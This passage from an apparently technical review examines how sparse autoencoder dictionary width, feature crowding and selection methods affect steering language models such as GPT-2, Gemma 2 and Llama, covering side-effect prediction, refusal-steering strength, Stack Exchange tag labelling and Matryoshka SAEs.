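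Duan motivates the predictions with the first-order approximation described earlier, in which a small push along d changes later feature j by about α(gⱼ·d), where the gradient gⱼ points in the direction to which that feature is most sensitive. The feature adds to the collateral if the size of this change exceeds 0.05. If α = 1, d has length 1 and gⱼ has length 0.5, the feature counts once the cosine between d and gⱼ exceeds 0.1. A direction that overlaps modestly with many later features can therefore have a high count without overlapping strongly with any of them.

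Computing all those gradients would take about as much work as steering. Duan instead uses decoder crowding, which takes less computation. It is the average absolute cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and those of its nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A feature whose direction lies close to many others probably overlaps with more of what the later layers respond to. This inference may not hold, because crowding is measured between features at layer 16, while collateral depends on features at layer 20. Duan treats the argument as motivation and uses measurements to test it.

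The approximation also shows that dividing by the effect does not remove the influence of strength, so scores from different strengths are not comparable. Doubling α doubles the effect, but it also adds to the count every later feature that was between half the threshold and the threshold. In GPT-2 small, raising the strength from 0.5 to 1 raised the collateral per unit effect of the cleaner features from 0.76 to 1.71.

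### Side effects stay predictable at the larger width

Duan tested whether side effects can be predicted before steering by fitting a linear model to 16 properties of each feature. These included crowding, the lengths of the encoder and decoder vectors, how often other features fire alongside the feature, and its direct effect on the logits, but not how strongly it activates. Duan scored the model by the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects on held-out features. The baseline used only how often a feature fires.

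Averaged over eight targets, the 16 properties beat the baseline by 0.451 in the narrower dictionary and by 0.420 in the wider one. Four of the eight targets show what lies behind the average for the narrower dictionary:

| Target | Firing frequency alone | 16 properties | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | −0.04 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Collateral | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Stability | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
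| Collateral per unit effect | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

The gain is largest for the size of the effect, which is not a side effect. This gain is also the easiest to explain, because decoder directions in these dictionaries differ in length, and decoder length was the best single predictor of effect at both widths. The gain for collateral per unit effect, the measure that matters most for precision, was 0.31.

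The predictions' gain over a stronger baseline, which used only how strongly a feature activates, was smaller in the wider dictionary (0.266) than in the narrower one (0.386). For stability, the wider dictionary had the higher correlation (0.36 versus 0.29) after Duan removed the part of stability that effect size and related quantities explain. The fourfold increase in width therefore did not make steering effects unpredictable.

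### Screening for clean features weakens

A forecast is useful if it helps someone choose better features. Duan trained the model on some of the features to predict a single cleanliness score:

Q = Z(stability) − Z(log(1 + collateral per unit effect))

Z puts the two terms on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Duan then ranked the remaining features by predicted Q, dropped those with an unusually large or small predicted effect, and took 25 from the top and 25 from the bottom. For the final test, Duan steered with both groups in 256 new passages.

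| Dictionary | Measure | Predicted clean | Predicted messy | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | Collateral per unit effect | 0.209 | 0.281 | 0.00013 |
| 32,000 | Stability | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.28 |
| 32,000 | Effect | 12.82 | 12.85 | 0.74 |
| 128,000 | Collateral per unit effect | 0.248 | 0.293 | 0.088 |
| 128,000 | Stability | 0.260 | 0.222 | 0.081 |
| 128,000 | Effect | 13.83 | 13.00 | 0.25 |

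In the narrower dictionary, screening lowered collateral by about a quarter. Clean and messy features had almost identical effects, so the clean ones were not simply weaker. The absolute gain is small. Multiplying the averages back suggests that a clean feature moved about 2.7 of the 1,024 panel features and a messy one about 3.6.

In the wider dictionary, the gap in collateral was smaller and no longer significant. Duan interprets this as a less stable benefit from screening, but that interpretation is uncertain because each group had only 25 features. The difference between the two gaps is 0.026, with a standard error of roughly 0.03 estimated from the p-values, so the data are compatible with screening working equally well at both widths. The gap in stability, however, grew from 0.009 to 0.038.

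The clearest sign of a real change comes from a version of the screen that used only the geometry of the encoder and decoder vectors, including crowding. At 32,000 features, the group it classed as clean had lower collateral than the group it classed as messy (0.221 against 0.267, p = 0.040). At 128,000, the clean group had higher collateral (0.270 against 0.254), though that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.40). This is a reason to recheck a geometric screen on each new dictionary.

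### Why these groups do not rank the two widths

We can't conclude that the narrower dictionary steers more cleanly, even though its clean group scored 0.209 and the wider dictionary's scored 0.248. The most serious of several problems is that Duan replaced the SAE at layer 20 as well as the one at layer 16, so the panel of later features used for scoring comes from a different dictionary at each width. Suppose the narrower SAE at layer 20 has one feature for San Francisco and the wider one has four. The same change in the activation could then add one feature to the count in the first case and four in the second. It could also add none in the second case, if the change is spread across the four features and each stays below 0.05.

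The groups also come from the two ends of a ranking by predicted cleanliness. If the predictions are less accurate in the wider dictionary, its clean group will contain more ordinary features and score worse, even if the average feature is equally clean at both widths. A fair comparison needs features not selected for cleanliness, or a selection method that works equally well in both dictionaries.

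Even the 300 starting features are not equivalent across the two widths. Duan excluded features that almost never fired at the last token of the 2,048 passages. With 50 active features per token, the average feature should fire in about three of those passages at the narrower width and in fewer than one at the wider width. The filter therefore probably removed many of the most specialised features from the larger dictionary, including those that splitting creates. The sample from the narrower dictionary fired in 1.7% of passages on average, about eleven times the average for that whole dictionary. Duan also did not pair features by concept, so a place-name feature at one width may be compared with a punctuation feature at the other.

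The pushes were also very small. In the wider dictionary, steering changed the model's next-token probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.0007, roughly the same as changing a coin's chance of heads from 50% to 52%. The first-order approximation should work well at that scale, but getting the model to write about a chosen topic takes a much stronger push, and the ranking of features could change as the push grows.

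### Gemma 2 2B with 16,000 and 65,000 features

Khan and colleagues turned the question around. They fixed the effect and asked how much strength each feature needed to produce it. The effect was a rise in how often the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B refused 100 prompts from a safety benchmark. With B(α, f) as the share of refusals when steering with feature f at strength α, they defined

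α*(f) = the smallest α for which B(α, f) − B(0) ≥ 0.10

If the model refuses 40 of the 100 prompts without steering, α* is the lowest strength at which it refuses at least 50. The study tested eight strengths: 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. Some features never produced a 10-point rise, so the study shows only that their α* is above 20 or does not exist.

The dictionaries are from Gemma Scope, at layer 20, so equal steering strengths add vectors of equal length, unlike in Llama. The dictionaries differ in more than width. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained the 16,000-feature dictionaries on 4 billion tokens and the 65,000-feature ones on 8 billion, and released versions with several levels of L0 at each width (*Gemma Scope*, 2024).

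The results for 100 features from each dictionary were almost the same:

| | 16,000 features | 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Features that never reached a 10-point rise | 12 | 11 |
| Mean α* of the others | 3.39 | 3.39 |
| Median α* of the others | 3 | 3 |
| Mean neighbour density | 0.194 | 0.323 |
| Correlation between density and α* | −0.288 | −0.435 |

The wider dictionary's refusal features needed no more steering strength than the narrower dictionary's, and they failed no more often. If splitting had weakened them, the required strength or the failure rate should have been higher. This is the most direct evidence so far against the idea that extra width weakens individual features, but it covers one behaviour at one layer, and several parts of the method could hide a difference.

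The way Khan and colleagues selected features limits what this result shows. They ranked each dictionary's features by how much more often they fired on the safety prompts than on neutral text, kept the top 300, and then dropped those with too little effect on the output. The top 300 are 1.8% of the smaller dictionary but less than 0.5% of the larger one. If the typical feature became weaker with width, choosing from four times as many features could make up for it. The result is reassuring for someone who screens features before steering, but it is weak evidence about a feature picked at random.

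The grid of strengths is also coarse. Of the 88 features in the smaller dictionary that reached the threshold, 23 did so at a strength of 2, 39 at 3, 25 at 5 and one at 10. A feature that needs a strength of 3.1 and one that needs 4.9 both count as 5. The true mean for that dictionary could be between about 2.1 and 3.39, so identical measured means do not rule out a sizeable difference between the dictionaries.

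The classifier is another source of error, because it looked for stock phrases such as "I cannot". In a check on 160 outputs, it caught 46 of the 80 refusals that an independent judge identified, a recall of 57.5%, and raised one false alarm. At that recall, a rise of about 17 percentage points in the true refusal rate would appear as a rise of only 10. This would affect both widths equally if their features caused the same kinds of refusal. But if features from one dictionary more often led the model to decline politely without a stock phrase, the classifier would make those features look weaker than they are.

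Finally, all 100 features are tested for their effect on refusal, though they have many different meanings. A feature for weapons and one for apologies could both raise refusal in different ways. A low α* therefore shows that adding the feature's direction makes the model refuse more, but not that the feature gives good control over its own concept. Khan and colleagues left side effects to future work. They discarded incoherent outputs, which made up about 24% of the total at layer 20, so steering did some damage that α* does not reflect.

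### Crowding marks a region of the model

Khan and colleagues designed the study to test whether geometry predicts α*. Their neighbour density, the mean cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbours, is nearly the same quantity as Duan's decoder crowding. In both Gemma dictionaries, features in denser neighbourhoods needed less strength. The correlation was stronger at the larger width (−0.435 compared with −0.288), but with fewer than 90 features in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. Density helped to rank features by α* but was almost no use for predicting its value.

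They attribute the pattern to neighbouring features. Moving the activation by α along one feature's direction also moves it by αc along any neighbour with a cosine similarity of c. If the neighbours promote refusal too, steering the feature takes less strength. In the larger Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with a general refusal direction as those of features that were difficult to steer.

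The neighbours do nothing during steering, because the model receives one vector and the other 65,000 directions exist only in the SAE. Deleting all of a feature's neighbours from the dictionary would greatly lower its density without changing its effect on the model. Density can therefore only be a sign of where the direction points. A feature surrounded by directions that promote refusal probably points towards refusal itself, and that would be enough to lower α*. The measurement in the 9B model cannot separate the effect of density from the effect of pointing towards refusal, because the researchers computed the refusal direction as the average of the selected features' decoder directions. A feature with many close neighbours among the selected features lies near that average almost by definition.

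Treating density as a marker also explains why features did not become easier to steer in the wider dictionary, even though mean density rose from 0.194 to 0.323. Adding directions to a dictionary, partly through splitting, makes every neighbourhood denser without changing the model. Khan and colleagues likewise conclude that the relevant measure is how crowded a feature is relative to others in its own dictionary. A density of 0.3 would be high in the smaller Gemma dictionary but slightly below average in the larger one.

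He and colleagues examined one such neighbourhood, starting from a feature at layer 15 of Llama for historic events that harmed humanity. They collected its nearest neighbours, six from the 32,000-feature dictionary and 24 from the 128,000-feature one. All of them concerned wars, pandemics, climate change, financial crises or similar threats. The least similar had a cosine similarity of 0.28, while the highest value among the same number of random directions was about 0.10. The wider dictionary also had a Brexit feature, and its closest match in the narrower one was a general feature for historical movements.

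The link between density and strength disappeared at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, near the end of the model. It reversed in Qwen3 8B, where features in denser neighbourhoods tended to have a higher α* because more of them never reached the threshold. Among the 98 of the 113 features that did reach it, density made no difference.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* attributes its higher steering success under a weight penalty to the loss of interfering features. Here too, an unused feature cannot interfere when steering adds another feature's direction, so either the surviving directions must have been better or the sample must have differed. The sample did differ, because success counts only features with a valid automatic explanation, which was all 300 without the penalty and 185 of 300 with it. The average cosine similarity between live directions was almost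 the same without the penalty (0.043) as with it (0.042), but that average covers all pairs and could miss a change among close neighbours.

### Does crowding buy effect at the price of precision?

In GPT-2 small, Duan found that crowding was the best single predictor of collateral, with a correlation of 0.466. Together with the results for Gemma, this suggests a trade-off, in which a crowded feature needs less strength but disturbs more of the model:

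| | Duan | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B |
| Held fixed | Strength of 1 | 10-point rise in refusal |
| Crowded features | Moved more later features | Needed less strength |
| Not measured | Effect on a chosen target | Side effects |

The two findings do not establish a trade-off, because the correlation of 0.466 is with the raw number of later features that moved at a fixed strength. If crowded features have larger effects of every kind per unit of strength, they will need less strength to reach a target and will also cause more side effects than other features at the same strength. Reducing the strength to what they need would then remove some or all of the extra side effects.

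In an invented example, the target effect and side effects both grow in proportion to steering strength, and the goal is a target effect of 12.

| Feature | Target effect per unit of strength | Side effects per unit of strength | Strength needed | Side effects at that strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 2 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Crowded, less precise | 3 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Crowded, equally precise | 3 | 4.5 | 4 | 18 |
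| Crowded, more precise | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 14 |

All three crowded features need less steering strength than the isolated one, as in Gemma, and cause more side effects at equal strength, as in GPT-2. They differ only in the last column, which neither study measured.

Whether affecting related features helps or hurts may depend on what the researcher wants. If steering with a feature for pandemics also strengthens the concepts of war and financial crises, that is an unwanted side effect for a text about pandemics but part of the goal for a text about threats in general. Refusal is a broad behaviour that many directions can trigger, so it is probably the kind of target that benefits most from having many features with similar directions.

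Duan's other results for GPT-2 give a partial answer. In the screening test, which used geometry alone, the messy group moved 15.1 later features on average and the clean group moved 12.1, or 20% fewer. The messy features also had a somewhat larger effect on the logits. Dividing by that effect gives 4.01 for the messy group and 3.49 for the clean group, which reduces the difference to 13% (p = 0.020). Some of the extra collateral therefore seems to be a real loss of precision. However, the screen used other properties besides crowding, and the effect included any change in the logits, not just change in a chosen target. The difference was also no longer significant when Duan doubled the strength (p = 0.20).

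The link between crowding and collateral may also be specific to GPT-2. Duan tested how well crowding measures alone could predict the count of later features. The cross-validated correlation was 0.43 in GPT-2 small, 0.17 in Gemma 2 2B and −0.05 in Pythia-70M. Duan's Gemma dictionary had 16,000 features and came from Gemma Scope, like the smaller of the two that Khan and colleagues used, but it was for layer 12 instead of layer 20. The evidence that crowding increases collateral is therefore weak in Gemma 2 2B, the model where crowding seems to reduce the strength needed for steering.

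### A test at matched effect

Comparing the precision of features requires bringing each one to the same target effect and measuring the side effects there. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, compared SAE features with an ordinary steering vector this way. With each method, they raised refusal in Gemma 2 9B until the model complied with at most 30% of harmful requests, down from 91%. Amplifying a group of SAE features required a smaller change to the activations than adding the vector, but it was less precise, lowering the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems by 19 percentage points, compared with 3 for the vector.

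Khan and colleagues plan a similar test for single features. They would measure each feature's side effects on unrelated benchmarks, such as science questions and a test of truthfulness, both at the feature's own α* and at a shared strength of 1. They would then score each feature by the average size of the change across benchmarks and by the share of benchmarks that change by more than a set amount. The results at the shared strength would show whether crowded features are risky when someone steers without tuning, but only the results at α* are relevant to the trade-off.

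To answer the question about width as well, the test would need a few additions:

1. Take dictionaries of two or more widths for the same layer, trained on the same number of tokens, and choose a good L0 for each.
2. Choose features for the same targets at each width, covering both crowded and isolated ones, and include narrow targets as well as broad ones like refusal.
3. Find each feature's α* by narrowing in on the threshold instead of using a fixed grid, with a classifier that recognises indirect cases of the target.
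4. At α*, measure the change in unrelated benchmarks, and count the later features that move in one downstream dictionary that stays the same for every width. Leave out later features that track the target.
5. Repeat the comparison for a smaller and a larger target effect, since the GPT-2 results show that an advantage at one strength can fade at another.

If crowding strengthens a feature's effect but makes it less precise, crowded features will cause more side effects at α* than isolated features with the same target. If crowding only strengthens the effect, the side effects will be about equal. If the neighbours of crowded features mostly contribute to the target, crowded features will cause fewer side effects. The comparison between widths would use the same measurements, averaged over all the features in each dictionary.

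Features that never reach the target have no α* at which to measure side effects. Leaving them out would make a dictionary look better than it is if many of its features fail and the few that work have few side effects. Comparisons should therefore report the share of features that fail alongside the side effects for each width. In the two Gemma dictionaries, 12% and 11% of features failed to reach a 10-point rise. The share would matter more with a higher target, since 30% of the features in the wider dictionary failed to reach a 20-point rise.

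## Finding a feature that steers in a dictionary of 131,000

Wu and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B with SAE features and measured average AxBench scores of 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31, compared with about 1.07 for prompting. The features came from dictionaries of about 131,000, so one possible explanation for the low SAE scores is that such wide dictionaries split concepts too finely for steering.

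Another possible explanation is that the benchmark tested the wrong features, or used wrong descriptions for the right ones. It took its concepts from feature descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE features. Small GPT models wrote most of these descriptions, and a feature with a wrong description scores zero even if it steers well towards something else. Wu and colleagues partly blame the descriptions because they often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas.

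AxBench cannot separate the two explanations because the model and the dictionary width changed together. Its dictionaries for the smaller Gemma 2 2B had only 16,000 features and scored about the same on average as the wider ones for the 9B model (0.164 against 0.166).

### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen kept the model and the width but changed how they chose and labelled the features. They used dictionaries of 131,000 features at layers 17 and 32 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Their labels were tags from eleven Stack Exchange sites, which are question-and-answer sites on subjects such as cooking, law and sports. A user might tag a post "baseball" and "mlb", for Major League Baseball.

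The method has five steps:

1. Turn every feature into a simple classifier. Compute the share of a post's tokens on which the feature fires, and predict the tag if that share exceeds a threshold. Try 19 thresholds from 5% to 95% and keep the best.
2. Score every pair of a feature and a tag with a calibrated F1, a version of F1 that does not depend on how common the tag is.
3. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts, because their scores are too noisy.
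4. Drop features with an output score below 0.001. This score, from Arad and colleagues, estimates how strongly a feature promotes its own tokens.
5. Keep the 50 best pairs that remain.

The first step favours features for the topic of a whole post, because a feature for one word, such as "short", almost never fires on more than 5% of the tokens. These dictionaries have an L0 of only 10 or 11, so at most about 200 features can pass that threshold in a typical post. Splitting can also push a topic below it. If three features divide a topic that covers 12% of the tokens, each fires on about 4% and none of them passes.

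### How F1 screens out split features

Suppose a dictionary has no general baseball feature, only separate features for pitching, batting and so on. When the pitching feature fires, the label "baseball" is nearly always correct, so its precision is high. But it misses posts about batting, so its recall is low. A feature for ball games in general would have high recall and low precision. Because F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high, selecting features by F1 screens out those that are narrower or broader than their label.

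The calibration weakens half of this screen. Let R be the share of tagged posts on which the classifier fires and f the share of untagged posts on which it fires. The calibrated score is then

F1 = 2R / (1 + R + wf), with w = (1 − π₀)/π₀

where π₀ is an assumed frequency for the tag. Ordinary F1 uses the tag's real frequency, so a rare tag scores lower than a common one for the same R and f. Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001 for every tag, which makes w equal to 999. Firing on one in a thousand untagged posts then costs a perfect feature as much as missing half of the tagged ones.

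The table shows an invented case with 10,000 posts, 100 of them tagged "baseball".

| Feature | Tagged posts it fires on | Other posts it fires on | Ordinary F1 | Calibrated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 90 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Baseball and some cricket | 90 | 40 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Pitching | 30 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Both scores rank a clean baseball feature first. If the dictionary has no such feature, ordinary F1 ranks the broad feature above the narrow one, and calibrated F1 does the reverse.

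Jørgensen and Hansen found that a low π₀ helped a great deal, and they suspect this is because people often leave out tags for side topics. A post about applying for a PhD, for example, may mention Europe without having the tag "Europe". A low π₀ favours a higher firing threshold, so the classifier responds mainly to posts that stay on the topic. Ordinary F1 did poorly at first but seemed to work well once they raised the minimum number of posts per tag from 20 to 50, so someone worried about split features might be able to use it without losing much.

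A narrow feature is not a problem if it gets a narrow tag, and the available tags range from broad to narrow. A feature for the professional baseball league, for example, can match "mlb" instead of "baseball". Problems arise when no tag fits. One feature labelled "equipment" made the model answer a question about eco-friendly holidays with advice on shoes. Another, labelled "training", made it fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth. The judge gave both answers 0 for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen count the second as a failure of the judge, since the topic is close to the label, but a feature for only one part of training would produce the same kind of answer.

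### Close to fine-tuning, still below prompting

For each pair, Jørgensen and Hansen clamped the feature at 20 strengths between 100 and 575 and had the model answer 20 instructions. With tags from several of the sites, the average score was about level with AxBench's figure for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights (0.602 at layer 20 and 0.580 at layer 31). Width alone cannot explain the original result, because other features from dictionaries of the same width did far better. The study included only one width, so a narrower dictionary might have done better still.

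Prompting still scored higher overall, but the features nearly matched it on the concept rating alone, so most of the remaining gap must lie in fluency and in following the instruction. When the model was steered with a "China" feature and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended sights in Beijing. That answer scored 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, and so 0 overall. An "alcohol" feature interfered less with the task. The model correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a warning to drink responsibly, and scored 1.5.

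The researchers had tuned their settings only on layer 32 and seven of the sites. The improvement carried over to layer 17 but not to Llama 3.1 8B, which they could not steer well with the Llama Scope dictionaries.

They also tested which parts of the method mattered. Dictionaries with a higher L0 steered about as well, and dropping the output score made only a modest difference. Matching a feature's firing to human tags was apparently enough to find features that steer, which surprised them. When they put the Neuronpedia labels back on the chosen features, those features still steered better than random ones, so the improvement did not come only from better labels.

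Three differences from AxBench make the size of the improvement hard to interpret:

- The labels are simpler. "Baseball" is easier to work into an answer, and easier for a judge to spot, than a long automatic description. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels.
- The choice of strength was more careful. Jørgensen and Hansen present tuning for each feature as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues had also chosen a strength for each concept. They chose it from five instructions, whereas the newer study used 15 at a time and averaged over many splits. This probably explains little, because random features with Neuronpedia labels scored about as low in the new study as in AxBench. The use of clamping should, if anything, have hurt. In AxBench, it lowered the layer 20 score from 0.191 to 0.126.
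- Only the best matches counted. A site with 100 eligible tags offers about 13 million pairs of a feature and a tag, and the method keeps 50.

The last difference may also explain an apparent conflict. Steering did not improve when Wu and colleagues picked the feature that best detected each concept, but they had to find a feature for every concept on a fixed list. Jørgensen and Hansen could drop any concept that the dictionary handled badly. AxBench therefore comes closer to measuring a typical feature, while the Stack Exchange study measures the best ones.

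### Choosing features by their effect

Arad and colleagues choose features by what they do to the output. They first find the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes most when one applies the model's final layer to it directly. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest firings that fall on those same tokens. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral phrase "In my experience," with and without strong steering. Of the 20 tokens, they take the one that the model ranks highest, with rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, and compute

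(1 − r/V) · p

The output score is the value with steering minus the value without it. For a highly ranked token, the first factor is close to 1, so the score is roughly the increase in that token's probability.

On Gemma 2 9B, they applied this filter to the AxBench features:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Published AxBench score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
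| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They report a nearly threefold improvement over the published scores. Compared with their own run without a filter, the strictest threshold multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, most of the improvement over the published score was there before they removed any features. They suggest that a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge could be responsible. Their judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while AxBench used GPT-4o-mini.

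The filter seems to work. In a separate test on 16,000-feature dictionaries, it roughly doubled how often the model wrote the promoted tokens, while random subsets of the same size brought no improvement. But each AxBench concept belongs to one feature, so removing a feature also removes its concept from the average and leaves anyone who needs that concept without a feature to steer with.

The output score may also favour narrow features, because it depends on a single token. A feature that raises one token's probability by 20 percentage points scores about 0.2. A broad feature that raises the probabilities of a hundred tokens by 0.2 points each has the same total effect but scores about 0.002. None of these studies compared the score with a feature's breadth.

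Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a general reason to look at a feature's effects. Ordinary text shows how a model responds only along the directions in which its activations naturally vary, and steering can push an activation outside that range. Two models could therefore behave identically on all the observed text but respond differently to steering. Any statistic about when features fire would be the same for both models, so it can't determine what steering will do.

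They instead use the gradient g of a chosen output, such as the log-probability of an answer, with the same small-push approximation as Duan's argument about side effects. In four pairs of models and SAEs, when zeroing a feature changed the output, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change 91% to 97% of the time. Linear probes were right only 17% to 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing, probably in part because the probe reads only the last token and predicts no change for a feature that never fires there.

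In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature that a statistical method had ranked first barely changed the probability, while zeroing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, so we can't tell from it how often a lower-ranked feature has a larger effect than the top-ranked one.

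This is consistent with the success of the Stack Exchange tags. The proof only rules out a guarantee, and the 50 best matches among millions may be the cases where what a feature fires on matches its effect on the output. Gradients are also limited, because they describe small pushes towards a specified output, while steering towards a topic takes a large push and has no single correct next token.

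### Ninety dictionaries of the same width

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs with more interpretable features also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five architectures and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature and then predict which new passages would activate it. They measured steering with the AxBench score.

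The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that in a random pair of the SAEs, the more interpretable one also steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs (0.54 at an L0 of 50) and slightly negative at an L0 of 520, though each of these groups had only 15 SAEs. This is compatible with Jørgensen and Hansen's finding that L0 made little difference, because interpretability can predict steering performance better among sparse dictionaries even if they steer no better on average.

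Wang and colleagues then chose features by how much amplifying them changed the probability of the model's most likely next token. The average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. Selecting by output score gave 0.233 on the 2B model and 0.255 on the 9B model. These results probably overstate the new method's benefit, because the researchers tried several cutoffs, some of which kept a single feature, and reported the best one for each SAE.

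They conclude that the link between interpretability and steering disappears after selection, with a correlation of −0.069. But this correlation is between interpretability and the percentage by which selection improved each SAE, so it is weak evidence about the steering scores after selection. For example, if selection raises an interpretable SAE's score from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less interpretable one's from 0.10 to 0.20, both improve by 100%. Interpretability then does not predict the gain, but the interpretable SAE still scores twice as high.

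All 90 SAEs had 16,384 features. The study therefore shows how much selection matters at one width and offers no evidence about width itself.

### Why selection is confounded with width

Selecting a fixed number of features favours a wider dictionary, as it may have done in the refusal tests by Khan and colleagues. Suppose steering quality follows the same normal distribution in dictionaries of 16,384 and 131,072 features, and someone can rank the features perfectly. The best 50 will average about 3.05 standard deviations above the mean in the narrower dictionary and 3.62 in the wider one. The wider dictionary's typical feature could therefore be more than half a standard deviation worse, and its best 50 would still match the narrower dictionary's. Imperfect selection scores, which are all anyone has in practice, shrink this advantage but don't reverse it.

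Random sampling has the opposite bias if extra width mostly adds rare or narrow features. A random draw will often land on one of these, so the dictionary will score badly even if it has an excellent feature for every concept anyone wants. Pruning can then raise the average score without improving any feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that steering success doubled after about 90% of the features collapsed, and raises the question of whether the penalty simply selects a smaller dictionary. An ordinary SAE with 1,500 features might have learned much the same ones.

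A study could separate the effect of width from that of selection by testing the same concepts at every width, as in the matched-effect comparison proposed earlier. It would need to use the same rule to pick the best feature for each concept and count a concept with no usable feature as a failure. The Stack Exchange method would suit this test if it kept the best feature for every tag instead of the best 50 pairs.

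### The work a wide dictionary leaves to its user

The share of features that steer may not change much with dictionary width. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) found that 10% to 15% of SAE features were steerable in the deeper layers of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The share was similar for the model's own neurons, but there are far more features than neurons. In samples of a quarter of each, features could steer towards about 550 of 5,000 words and neurons towards about 50.

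Joseph and colleagues did not compare dictionary widths. If 11% of features steered a language model at any dictionary width, a dictionary of 16,000 features would have about 1,800 that steer, and one of 131,000 would have about 14,400. Someone using the larger dictionary would have to tell those 14,400 apart from nearly 117,000 that don't steer.

Testing every feature is slow. Arad and colleagues' output score takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU, or 27 hours for the smaller dictionary and nine days for the larger. Using gradients is much faster, because a single backward pass for each prompt yields g, and its dot products with all the decoder directions give a prediction for every feature. A user could rank the whole dictionary by these predictions and then steer at full strength with only the most promising features.

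It is harder to reduce the amount of labelled text, because checking whether a label fits takes more text as features become narrower. Collecting 50 examples of a concept that occurs in one post in a hundred takes about 5,000 posts, but for a concept that occurs in one post in ten thousand it takes about 500,000.

It also helps to look at precision and recall separately before combining them into F1, because high precision with low recall suggests a split feature. Someone who wants the model to write about muscle growth can relabel the "training" feature and use it as it is. Steering towards training in general requires looking for the other features that cover parts of it, for instance among the feature's nearest neighbours as Liu and colleagues did, and then checking that steering with the group brings up more than muscle growth.

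## Matryoshka dictionaries and the survival of general features

If training kept one feature for a whole concept alongside the features for its parts, nobody would have to search a wide dictionary for the scattered parts. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) proposed a training loss for this purpose in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary one, but its first features must also reconstruct the activation on their own.

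### The nested loss

Let ĥ(m) be the reconstruction from the first m features, leaving out the constant vector that every reconstruction includes:

ĥ(m) = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training uses several nested sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < n, where n is the full width, and adds up their errors:

loss = ‖h − ĥ(m₁)‖² + ‖h − ĥ(m₂)‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ(n)‖²

The last term is the ordinary reconstruction error. The full loss also includes any sparsity penalty and a term that stops features from becoming permanently inactive. For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues used dictionary sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Feature 1 therefore affects all five reconstruction errors, while feature 60,000 affects only the last.

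A small example shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose a parent p has three children, c₁, c₂ and c₃, at most one of which occurs at a time. All four directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The dictionary has four features, and its only inner level contains just feature 1, which outputs p. Each active feature adds λ to the loss at every level that includes it. The table gives the loss for the activation p + c₁.

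| | Feature 1 fires with or without a child | Feature 1 is off when a child is present |
|---|---|---|
| Error with feature 1 only | 1 | 2 |
| Error with all four features | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty with feature 1 only | λ | 0 |
| Penalty with all four features | 2λ | λ |
| Total | 1 + 3λ | 2 + λ |

Only the second and fourth rows apply to an ordinary SAE, so switching feature 1 off saves λ without adding error. The child's feature writes p + c₁, which supplies the missing p. The inner level of a Matryoshka SAE cannot use the child's feature, so switching feature 1 off adds 1 to the error there. This lowers the total loss only if λ is above ½. The same comparison applies to c₂ and c₃.

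The inner level's error is also lower when the first feature represents the parent. Suppose the parent occurs alone 10% of the time and with each child 5% of the time. The average inner error is then 0.15 if the first feature represents the parent, but 0.30 if it outputs p + c₁ and fires only on child c₁.

This protection works only when a boundary between nested dictionaries separates the parent feature from the child. If both are among the first 2,048 features, every error term includes both, and training favors absorption as much as it does in an ordinary SAE. This probably explains why absorption increased when Bussmann and colleagues used three nested sizes instead of five, and decreased slightly when they used ten. However, the ten-level dictionary reconstructed activations less well, and its features were harder to interpret.

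### From a synthetic tree to Gemma 2 2B

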